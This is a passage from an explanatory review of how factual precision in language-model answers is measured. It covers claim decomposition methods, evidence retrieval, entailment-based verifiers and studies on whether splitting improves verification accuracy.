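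They tested it on the same biographies used to compare splitting methods. The table shows factual precision. The 33.0% for splitting alone is the earlier result for the logic-based prompt. Where a procedure includes rewriting, the "alone" column is for the rewritten subclaims.

| Procedure | Subclaims per biography | Checked alone | Checked with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
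| Split, then rewrite | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewrite, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both at once (DnD) | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The score for the same biographies therefore ranges from 33.0% to 61.5%. Duplicate subclaims explain a little of this range. Filtering them out lowered the score for rewriting first from 44.6% to 40.9%.

When the verifier checked DnD's short subclaims with the context instead of alone, 16.5% of its verdicts changed from false to true and only 0.5% changed from true to false. Wanner and colleagues conclude that context makes correct subclaims easier to verify. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it once the context named Susan Sarandon.

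The scores may also have risen because the verifier treated the context as evidence. The prompt tells it to base its answer on the reference document and the context, but the context restates the subclaim under test. A verifier that relies on the context this way will accept a false subclaim because the biography asserts it. This did not always happen, since the verifier correctly rejected a false statement about Matthew Perry's role in a sitcom. But the study reports only score changes and selected examples, not accuracy against human labels, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from correct judgments.

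People may be less likely to make this mistake. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used DnD to split Wikipedia articles and showed annotators both versions of each subclaim.

### Sentences that should yield no subclaim

Some sentences can't be checked however much context they keep. If the answer about the Velo Bridge ended with "Visit it at sunset", that sentence would make no claim for evidence to support. A splitter that extracts a subclaim from it anyway will lower the score even though the sentence states nothing false.

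*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one such claim, although an atomic splitter would divide it into several. The model reads each sentence with the user's question, up to three sentences before it and one after it to fill in names and dates. It skips advice, fiction and opinion.

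The number of claims varies with the kind of text, as it should. GPT-4's biographies yielded 2.08 claims per sentence and its short stories only 0.03. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The setup somewhat favored VeriScore, because the annotators were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and the researchers had left out SAFE's own filter for irrelevant claims to save time and money. But the filter may not have helped much, since in a separate test on 211 claims it removed 11%, and more than half of those were relevant.

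Other statements sound factual but are too vague to check. For example, SAFE extracted "All My Sons has key themes". VeriScore also extracts some vague claims, including one that a group of archaeologists found Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The claim includes no year or name, so a failed search would be only weak evidence that the discovery didn't happen.

### Claimify

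Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a system from Microsoft Research called Claimify, which can also decline to interpret a sentence. It works in three stages, each with its own prompt:

1. **Selection.** The model drops sentences with nothing to verify and trims the others. From a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and removes "mind blowing".
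2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. One sentence mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", who may have made either the announcement or the project. If readers of the context would probably agree on one meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make it clear. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
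3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into subclaims that stand alone, with inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

The brackets show which words the model added. The disambiguation stage discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular method cannot discard sentences and relies on the model's knowledge of people's names. More recently, Magomere and colleagues included a similar option in their splitter, which can output "Cannot be decontextualized".

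Claimify was tested on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators, one of them an author, marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and judged that 63% of the sentences did. Their agreement coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

Two of the evaluation's three measures are entailment and coverage. Entailment is the share of subclaims that follow from the sentence and its context. Coverage is an F1 score that rewards including the verifiable parts of a sentence and leaving out the rest. For example, from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good splitter keeps the numbers of stars and stripes and drops "iconic".

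The third measure tests whether missing context changes the verdict. A language model rewrites each subclaim with as much context as possible, and the evaluator searches for evidence and reaches a verdict on both versions. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a podcast about electric cars. The evaluator might find evidence that he opposes regulation of AI and judge the subclaim false, while the fuller version would be judged true. The subclaim passes if both versions get the same verdict, unless the two verdicts rest on evidence about different things.

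| Method | Entailment | Coverage | Passed the context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.6% |

These results are with GPT-4o, and those in the last column used Bing for searches. Claimify's clearest advantage is in coverage. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly every sentence, while VeriScore found them in only 40%. But with Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, Claimify and VeriScore were within 0.1 points of each other on coverage. The coverage test also excluded the sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, so it did not count the clear parts lost with them.

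The methods score within two points of each other on the context test, and Claimify's lead over VeriScore is not statistically significant with Bing. Removing the disambiguation stage also made no significant difference on this test, although it lowered coverage to 75.9%.

Missing context was often harmless. Only 16.3% of Claimify's subclaims had no context left to add, yet 80.5% passed, so about 64% lacked some context without harming the verdict. Some of the failures may also be due to the searches, since each version of a subclaim retrieved its own evidence.

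### Should an evaluator rewrite subclaims or read them in context?

Kamoi and colleagues suggested in *WICE* that the natural unit is a subclaim read in its context. One of their examples is a subclaim that begins "The fresco is of figures". Specifying which fresco would add so much text that the subclaim would lose some of the benefit of splitting. They said this view still needed experimental support. In their tests, giving the verifier the text around a claim did not improve its verdicts. They thought this was because their evidence came from the pages that Wikipedia cited, which were already about the right subject.

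That explanation suggests that how much context a subclaim needs depends on where the evidence comes from. If an evaluator already has the right document, such as the passage about the Velo Bridge, "It opened in 1932" may need no rewriting. If the evidence comes from a search, the query has to name the bridge. A reasonable compromise is to search with the rewritten subclaim, then check the original in context and tell the verifier not to treat that context as evidence. Neither of the two 2024 studies tested this. Gunjal and Durrett compared rewritten subclaims with human labels but did not try the originals in context. Wanner and colleagues tried both but had no human labels for comparison.

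## How is a subclaim checked against evidence?

An evaluator that hasn't been given the two-sentence passage has to search the web to check the subclaim "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932". Song and colleagues use the simplest method, entering the subclaim itself as a Google query and keeping up to ten results. For each result, the verifier reads the title, the link and the snippet, which is the line or two of text that Google shows under the title. If one snippet says "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932" and no other result contradicts it, the verifier labels the subclaim "supported".

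If another snippet dates the opening to 1934, the verdict is "inconclusive", because the results both support and contradict the same part of the subclaim. Song and colleagues also use this label when the results leave part of the subclaim unsettled. They found very few subclaims that the results directly contradicted, so they merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label.

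One search query is often not enough to check a subclaim. In SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model sends queries to Google over several steps and then decides whether the results support the subclaim. Such a loop can work as in *FactBench* (2024), where the prompt in each round includes the model's earlier queries and their results, and the model has to write a query that looks for something new. If the first search for the Velo Bridge returned only its location, the second might be "Velo Bridge opening ceremony".

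Newer systems are designed to search less. In *FIRE* (2024), the model decides at each step whether to give a verdict or write another search query. In *EAVer* (2026), one model splits the answer into subclaims, rates its confidence in each, and groups them by the person or thing they describe. It searches only for groups that contain a subclaim rated below "high", and reuses the results for the whole group.

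A verdict made without a search relies on what the model learned in training, so it no longer measures whether any chosen evidence supports the subclaim. It can also be much less accurate. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check subclaims from biographies it had written, its F1 score for finding the unsupported ones was 25.4 out of 100 without a search and 80.2 with passages from Wikipedia. EAVer should lose less accuracy because it skips the search only when the model's confidence is high, but high-confidence verdicts can still be wrong.

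### Where the evidence comes from

A fixed reference such as Wikipedia lets researchers test every model against the same evidence. Min and colleagues used a copy from April 2023, cut it into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and retrieved the five passages that best matched each subclaim. They searched only the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. This avoids most confusion between people, but it misses facts recorded elsewhere. For example, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own page doesn't mention that he worked there.

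Some true facts are not in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of 30 subclaims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found it for three. One of the three was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was listed on Google Books.

Checking a claim against the documents that an answer cites tests whether those documents support it. The presence of a citation is only weak evidence of support. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. An evaluator can also combine cited pages with other sources. In *DailyReport* (2026), the verifier uses both the cited pages and pages from a web search to decide whether a claim is correct, and separately measures whether the claim is consistent with its citation.

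Open web search offers the widest range of evidence but gives the evaluator the least control over it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that web pages vary in reliability and that some are fact-checks, which reveal the verdict. They accepted pages only from a list of 1,397 domains, including government sites, newspapers and publicly traded companies, and excluded two fact-checking sites.

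### Reading a long document

Finding the right document does not settle which part of it to read. The evidence in *WICE* averages about 120 sentences per claim, too long for the entailment models of 2023, which estimate the probability that one text entails another. Kamoi and colleagues therefore cut each document into chunks of up to 256 tokens, scored each chunk separately and kept the highest score:

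score(c, E) = max P(c is entailed by p), for chunks p in E,

where c is the claim and E is the evidence. The idea is that one good passage is enough, whatever the rest of the document contains. Chunks worked much better than single sentences. The same model, with no training on this dataset, had a claim-level F1 of 64.3 with chunks and 48.0 with sentences.

The alternative is to retrieve the most relevant sentences and judge them together. Kamoi and colleagues retrieved the top seven. The table shows how well their best model, which has 3 billion parameters, identified fully supported claims after training on the dataset.

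| Evidence given to the model | Claim-level F1 |
|---|---|
| Every chunk, keeping the maximum | 72.1 |
| Seven retrieved sentences | 72.9 |
| The correct sentences, supplied by annotators | 78.0 |
| Human performance, on 50 claims | 83.3 |

Retrieval beat the maximum by less than a point, and only when the retriever also saw the text around each sentence. Without that text, retrieval scored 71.1. Supplying the correct sentences closed about half of the remaining gap to human performance, so finding the evidence was much of the difficulty in 2023.

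Taking the maximum chunk score fails when no single chunk contains enough evidence to support the subclaim. Suppose an evaluator splits the Velo Bridge passage between its two sentences and checks "Ana Ruiz designed the Velo Bridge". The first chunk, "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932", doesn't mention Ruiz. The second, "Its designer was the engineer Ana Ruiz", doesn't identify the bridge. If the chunks score 0.02 and 0.40, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the subclaim, even though the full passage supports it. Overlapping chunks would solve this case, but wouldn't help if the two sentences came from different articles.

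Taking the maximum can also make a verifier too lenient. A single mistaken high score among 30 chunks is enough for acceptance, and a chunk that contradicts the claim has no effect on the result. HallDetect, a system by Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, addresses the second problem by subtracting the strongest contradiction from the strongest support:

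score(c) = max P(entailment) − max P(contradiction).

The two maxima may come from different chunks. HallDetect also divides the document five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, to compare each subclaim with both long and short passages. In one example, a summary says that a mayor opposed a new rail line, while the article quotes her on its benefits. The highest support value is 0.18 and the highest contradiction value is 0.86, so the score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. Another subclaim, about underground parking that the article never mentions, gets −0.15. If one page dated the Velo Bridge to 1932 and another to 1934, the two maxima would roughly cancel, leaving a score near zero.

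### FActScore's automatic estimators

Min and colleagues wanted to replace their human annotators with a program, and they tried four kinds of verifier:

- **Memory only.** A language model reads the subclaim followed by "True or False?"
- **Retrieval.** The model first reads the five retrieved passages.
- **Word likelihood.** A different model hides each token of the subclaim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely the hidden token is. If the average is too low, the subclaim is unsupported.
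- **Retrieval and word likelihood.** The subclaim is supported only if both methods accept it.

The last combination guards against a language model's biases. The language model labeled "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as supported even when given retrieved passages, probably because of his name. The word-likelihood method labeled it as unsupported, based on a passage that describes him as a Canadian architect.

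The next table shows the results for ChatGPT's biographies. LLaMA here is a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The last column is the F1 score for finding unsupported subclaims.

| Verifier | Estimated factual precision | F1 on unsupported subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 58.3% | – |
| LLaMA, memory only | 50.5% | 52.2 |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 75.4% | 61.9 |
| LLaMA, retrieval and word likelihood | 58.7% | 70.5 |
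| ChatGPT, memory only | 90.1% | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 65.1% | 80.2 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval and word likelihood | 53.6% | 77.8 |

LLaMA with both methods estimated the average score most accurately, coming within 0.4 points of the human score, even though it made more mistakes on individual subclaims than ChatGPT with retrieval. LLaMA's mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out. ChatGPT found unsupported subclaims more reliably, but its score was off by 6.8 points because most of its mistakes were accepting subclaims it should have rejected.

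An average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. About 41 of every 100 subclaims in these biographies were unsupported, and LLaMA with both methods rejected about the same number. By a rough calculation, its F1 of 70.5 implies that it caught about 29 of the 41, missed 12, and wrongly rejected 12 others. About 24 of every 100 verdicts were therefore wrong, but the average barely changed because the misses and wrong rejections offset each other.

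The cancellation also depends on which system generated the text. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the same LLaMA verifier underestimated factual precision by 9.9 points, while ChatGPT with retrieval was off by only 0.8 points. Min and colleagues recommend running both verifiers, which is sensible for comparing models but doesn't help a reader identify which sentences to distrust.

Replacing the models that split and check the text can change every score while leaving the ranking almost intact, so a score means little unless the verifier is named. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the procedure with open models for both steps. Its scores for ten language models correlated at over 0.99 with those from Min and colleagues' two best estimators. But GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under the earlier estimators.

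### Small verifiers and large ones

Checking dozens of subclaims per answer with a large model is expensive, so researchers have trained small models for the task. The main difficulty is finding training examples that require careful reading. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, then a document containing both. For "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932", the pair might be "The Velo Bridge opened in the same year as the town's first cinema" and "The cinema opened in 1932." Removing either sentence leaves a document that looks almost the same but no longer supports the fact. A second method starts with real documents and removes sentences from them.

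The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these examples plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels, it scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107, or about 0.8 cents per claim, with GPT-4.

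Progress since then has been modest. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading systems as of November 2026, when the benchmark had eleven datasets. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.5%. On the original ten datasets it averages 78.4%, about three points above GPT-4's average in 2024. Some of the remaining errors may be in the benchmarks themselves. Researchers have found mislabeled examples and built a cleaned-up alternative called ClearFacts.

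Nimble is a "decision model", which answers a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's own product checks each claim with two commercial decision models and uses a general frontier model only if they don't both confidently accept the claim. Hobbs and Hinson compared the product with its component models on 2,992 claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
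|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The verifiers have similar balanced accuracies but would give the same text quite different scores. If 80% of an answer's subclaims are supported, then at the rates in the table, decision model A would measure a factual precision of about 78%, and the frontier model about 68%.

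Other recent studies also find general models too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that eight models rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of deliberately altered claims, depending on the type of change. The models' more common mistake was rejecting citations that supported the claim. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but cost did not predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging whether a source was relevant.

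Larger models can withhold a verdict more often than smaller ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), every verifier received sufficient evidence and could answer "not enough information". A model with 27 billion parameters gave that answer for 151 claims, and one with 9 billion gave it for 93. The larger model correctly accepted 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller one, although it was right slightly more often when it gave a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested ten models on identical evidence and found a case where the larger model withheld fewer verdicts. Its 122-billion-parameter model withheld a verdict on 28 supported or refuted claims, compared with 37 for a 27-billion-parameter model.

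HallDetect uses less compute. A language model splits the answer, an entailment model with 435 million parameters checks every subclaim, and both run on one consumer graphics card. The system flags the whole answer if any subclaim scores zero or below. On news summaries, its F1 for finding unfaithful answers was between 73 and 77, depending on the model that did the splitting. The same language models scored between 32 and 59 when they judged the answers directly.

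Because HallDetect is strict, it caught at least 96% of the unfaithful news summaries but also flagged many faithful ones, which made up between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged. On summaries of dialogue, its best F1 was only 36. Oukelmoun and colleagues compressed all the language models to fit the hardware, which may have hurt the direct judges most. They also did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest rival, or measure running times, so its advantage over other small verifiers is unproven.

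### When the verifier has to find the passage

Many of these tests give the verifier the right document. In an October 2026 study, Niwa and colleagues varied how much of the search the verifier had to do itself. They began with 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Eleven language models generated 170 answers, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, split all the answers into 1,913 usable subclaims.

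Three professional annotators read up to ten web pages for each subclaim and chose a label:

| Label | Share of subclaims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate, such as an opinion | 9.1% |

A two-label score that leaves out the last group would give these answers a factual precision of 53%, although the evidence contradicts only 14% of the subclaims. The annotators also marked whether each subclaim answered the question directly (25%), added related information (65%) or was irrelevant (9%).

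If one annotator found support and the others answered "not enough information", the final label was "supported". This rule makes sense when one person finds a passage that the others missed, but it also lets a single misreading decide the label. Two more annotators relabeled 50 subclaims, and both matched the original label in 94% of cases. They were given the passage behind the original label, so this tested how they read the passage but not whether they would have found it.

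Human annotation cost about $7.50 per subclaim, for nine minutes of labor across the three annotators. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, which works out to between 10 and 15 cents per subclaim. Most of their biographies had one annotator, who could check every subclaim against the same encyclopedia.

Niwa and colleagues then tested six models on the 1,738 subclaims that could be evaluated. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how the models scored when they saw each subclaim without the rest of the answer. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three remaining labels.

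| Evidence supplied | Open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44–49 | 55 | 60 |
| The passage that decided the label | 69–75 | 77 | 75 |
| A long extract from the page containing it | 57–67 | 70 | 72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 46–62 | 70 | 71 |

All six models performed similarly when they were given the deciding passage, with 8 points between the best and the worst. That gap grew to 25 points when they had to find the passage in several pages. The two commercial models did almost as well with ten pages as with one, but all four open models did worse. Real searches are harder because they may not return the deciding passage, which the researchers always included among the extracts.

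All six models were also less accurate on direct answers to the question, which are the subclaims that matter most, than on supporting details. The gap was 4 to 12 percentage points and was statistically significant for only three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy when it read a single page, at 74.6%, but it got 67.0% of the direct answers right, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1.

Adding the date on which the researchers collected the evidence had a less consistent effect. They tried this because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. It shifted scores by up to 6 points, but the change was significant for only three models.

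Showing the verifier the original question and the full answer had the largest effect. When the verifier already had the deciding passage and the date, adding the question and answer lowered the open models' scores from 67–75 to 33–37. The share of subclaims that one of them, LLM-jp-4, labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%. GPT-5.1's score fell from 78 to 71, and Sonnet 5's fell from 76 to 75.

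The prompt told the models to use the answer only to work out what the subclaim referred to, but the open models seem to have treated it as evidence anyway. Checking a subclaim in its context is therefore risky with small models, even with a warning to the verifier. Giving the verifier a single rewritten sentence instead of the whole answer might do less harm, but Niwa and colleagues did not test that.

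## Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Splitting shows a reader which part of an answer lacks support, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdict on the whole answer more accurate. To find out whether it does, researchers have to run the same verifier on the same texts with and without splitting. Several well-known studies didn't run it without splitting.

### Simpler checks, but more of them

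The argument for splitting is that it makes each check easier. A verifier judging the whole Velo Bridge sentence has to look for five pieces of information and notice if one is missing, but it only has to look for one when judging "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932". A short subclaim also makes a more focused search query.

But splitting can drop or distort information, or lose the relation between two pieces. It also creates more verdicts to get wrong. If a verifier judges each subclaim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of judging all five subclaims correctly is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 23 subclaims, the average that Min and colleagues' prompt produced in one recent test, the chance falls to 31%.

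These errors mostly cause the evaluator to reject fully supported texts. Suppose an evaluator accepts a sentence only if the verifier accepts every subclaim. A sentence with five supported subclaims passes about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A sentence with four supported subclaims and one unsupported one passes only if the verifier misses the unsupported subclaim and accepts the rest, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). Balanced accuracy is therefore about 87%, so splitting improves accuracy only if the verifier's balanced accuracy on whole sentences is lower than that.

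In practice, errors are rarely independent. A verifier that misreads a passage may get several subclaims wrong at once. Because errors cluster this way, the chance of getting every subclaim right is higher than 77%. Evaluators can also relax the strict rule, and several of the studies below use the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply.

### The first comparison

In 2023, Kamoi and colleagues tested whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. They used an entailment model to score each claim whole, then used the same model to score its subclaims and combined those scores with the harmonic mean. They measured AUROC, the percent chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

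| Test set | Model | Whole claim | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | Large, trained on WiCE only | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| WiCE | Large, trained on other entailment data first | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | Smaller, not trained on WiCE | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | Large, not trained on WiCE | 89.5 | 88.8 |

The six-point gain in the first row is the most impressive, but extra training improved the model just as much without splitting. Of the models not trained on WiCE, the smaller one improved with splitting on all four test sets that Kamoi and colleagues tried, and three of those gains were significant. The larger one improved on three, but only one gain was significant. For two of the test sets, including PAWS, they kept only the 500 longest claims, where splitting should help most.

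### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Later studies got conflicting results, and Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They combined three splitting prompts with up to three verifiers on four datasets. They searched for evidence on each subclaim separately, and for the baseline they searched for evidence on the whole text and checked it without splitting. The table shows balanced accuracy for Wikipedia sentences from WiCE and ChatGPT answers from FELM. AlignScore is an older verifier, and the MiniCheck version here has 7 billion parameters.

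| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | Song and colleagues' prompt | Kamoi and colleagues' prompt | Min and colleagues' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. The losses are clearer than the gains. MiniCheck lost between 3 and 9 points on WiCE, while no verifier in the table gained more than about two, and most of the gains were in verifiers that were barely better than guessing. MiniCheck's F1 on FELM rose from 48 to about 68, but its balanced accuracy hardly changed, so splitting probably just made it accept more answers, both correct and incorrect.

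Poor splits caused some of the loss in accuracy. Hu and colleagues sorted the mistakes into missing context, ambiguity, over-splitting and changed meaning, then had a language model look for them and revise the subclaims. With Min and colleagues' prompt, these revisions raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it scored on whole answers.

They summarize the trade-off in a formula:

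gain = A(s) × (1 − E) − A(w) × (1 − e)

A(s) is the verifier's accuracy on subclaims and A(w) is its accuracy on whole texts. E is the chance that the splitting or any of the searches introduces an error, and e is the chance that a single search does. As an invented example, suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak verifier that improves from 60% on whole texts to 75% on subclaims gains about 7 points overall, while a strong one that improves from 88% to 92% loses about 5. Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e, so the formula fits the pattern but doesn't prove what causes it.

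Their most informative experiment varied the length of the text and the number of subclaims separately. They joined sentences from Bing Chat's answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of subclaims. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Number of subclaims | One sentence | Five sentences | Nine sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no splitting) | 94 | 75 | 62 |
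| 3 | 91 | 86 | 67 |
| 6 | 89 | 83 | 73 |
| 9 | 85 | 79 | 62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made the verdicts less accurate. Splitting longer texts helped up to a point, but no finer split beat the best split with at most one subclaim per sentence, whatever the text's length. An evaluator who wants only a verdict on the whole text should therefore probably split much less than the usual prompts do, since they often produce several subclaims per sentence. This advice doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to find the error within a sentence.

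### Fitting the split to the verifier

If the best size for a subclaim depends on the verifier, a splitter could learn it. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) first measured how confident different verifiers were in subclaims of different sizes. They defined confidence as the gap between the verifier's probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, one Llama model was most confident about subclaims with a single piece of information, and an older one was most confident about those with two. A third model was most confident about subclaims with four, but its confidence varied by only about 0.002, so the difference hardly matters.

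Their system decides at each step whether to split a subclaim in two. During training, it receives a reward when the verifier becomes more confident. This reward doesn't require a correct label for every new subclaim, but it teaches the system to raise the verifier's confidence whether or not the verdict is right.

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.12 in accuracy, or 12 percentage points. That figure covers only claims from PerplexityAI's biographies that contain two or four pieces of information, and it compares the system with the average of four other splitters. For ChatGPT's claims of the same sizes, their published results work out to an average *loss* of about 11 points. Both averages include tests in which the verifier had no evidence. With retrieved evidence, the accuracies were:

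| Claims | Pieces of information | Average of four other splitters | Best of the four | Adaptive splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 2 | 50% | 68% | 75% |
| PerplexityAI | 4 | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 74% | 82% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 85% | 89% | 65% |

The adaptive splitter beat all four alternatives on PerplexityAI's claims but lost badly on ChatGPT's, which are longer, even though it made the verifier more confident on those claims than any other splitter did. Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims. Their comparison of splitters doesn't include unsplit claims, so it can't show whether adaptive splitting is better than not splitting.

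Magomere and colleagues reward correct verdicts directly. Their training changes only the splitter, while the verifier, the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, stays fixed. For each training sentence, they combine the verifier's probabilities for the subclaims into a single probability p and compute

reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. For a supported sentence, a p of 0.9 earns 0.99 and a p of 0.4 earns 0.64. Without the separate reward for the quality of the subclaims and the initial training on example splits, the splitter learned to split very little, at 1.5 subclaims per claim. It did better than the untrained model on PerplexityAI's biographies, which resembled its training data, but its F1 on FELM fell from 68.6 to 64.9.

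With the full training, average F1 across six test settings was 71.8, compared with 69.8 for Song and colleagues' prompt, 65.9 for Lu and colleagues' system and 65.5 for Min and colleagues' prompt. A model about 50 times larger, given the same instructions but none of this training, scored 71.1. The reinforcement learning used biographies written by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, as did four of the six tests. On the other two, FELM and a set of Bing Chat answers, other splitters did better. Lu and colleagues' higher F1 on the Bing Chat answers is misleading, though, because their system led the verifier to accept nearly everything and catch only 8% of the unsupported answers.

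Magomere and colleagues' main comparison also has no unsplit baseline. Hu and colleagues used the same verifier on FELM in a similar setup, so their unsplit result is a rough substitute. Their balanced accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 56.4% using Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter.

### Giving each subclaim its own evidence

Splitting also might not improve accuracy because the verifier still has to find the right passage for each subclaim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumors that spread on Twitter during breaking news. One post, for example, said that four cartoonists had died in the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and that its editor was critically wounded. The researchers split the rumors into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labeled each one true, false or unverified and marked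 the shortest passage of news coverage that justified the label.

Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then judged whether each rumor was true. In one setup, each subclaim in the prompt came with its own marked evidence. In the other, all the evidence for the rumor followed every subclaim. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included labels for the subclaims. Given the unsplit rumor and its evidence, the model had an F1 of 56.4.

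| Subclaim labels in the prompt | Own evidence | All the rumor's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, from annotators | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| None | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| Predicted by the same model | 59.6 | 43.4 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasize the gain in the first row, from 56.4 to 62.7, and conclude that splitting works when each subclaim has matching evidence and a reliable label. But a prompt with correct labels already contains most of the answer, so an evaluator who had them would hardly need a verifier. Without labels, splitting with matching evidence did slightly worse than not splitting.

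The last row is closer to real use, although people still chose the matching evidence. It comes from a smaller test set of 240 subclaims, so comparisons with the other rows are rough. The model's own labels were often wrong, and they made the verdicts much less accurate when all the evidence was repeated after each subclaim. They did much less harm when each subclaim came with its matching evidence, perhaps because the model could detect when a label didn't fit the passage beside it.

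Two other datasets had no marked evidence, so the researchers could test only subclaims without labels, with all the evidence repeated for each one. Splitting lowered F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on a collection of fact-checks from many fields and made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

### True parts, misleading whole

Even a perfect verifier can't find an error that no subclaim contains. Suppose some cables on the Velo Bridge failed in a storm, and the city then dismissed the bridge's engineer, Ana Ruiz. An answer might read, "The city dismissed Ana Ruiz. Cables on the bridge failed in a storm." A source would support both sentences, but a reader could easily conclude that the cables failed because Ruiz was gone.

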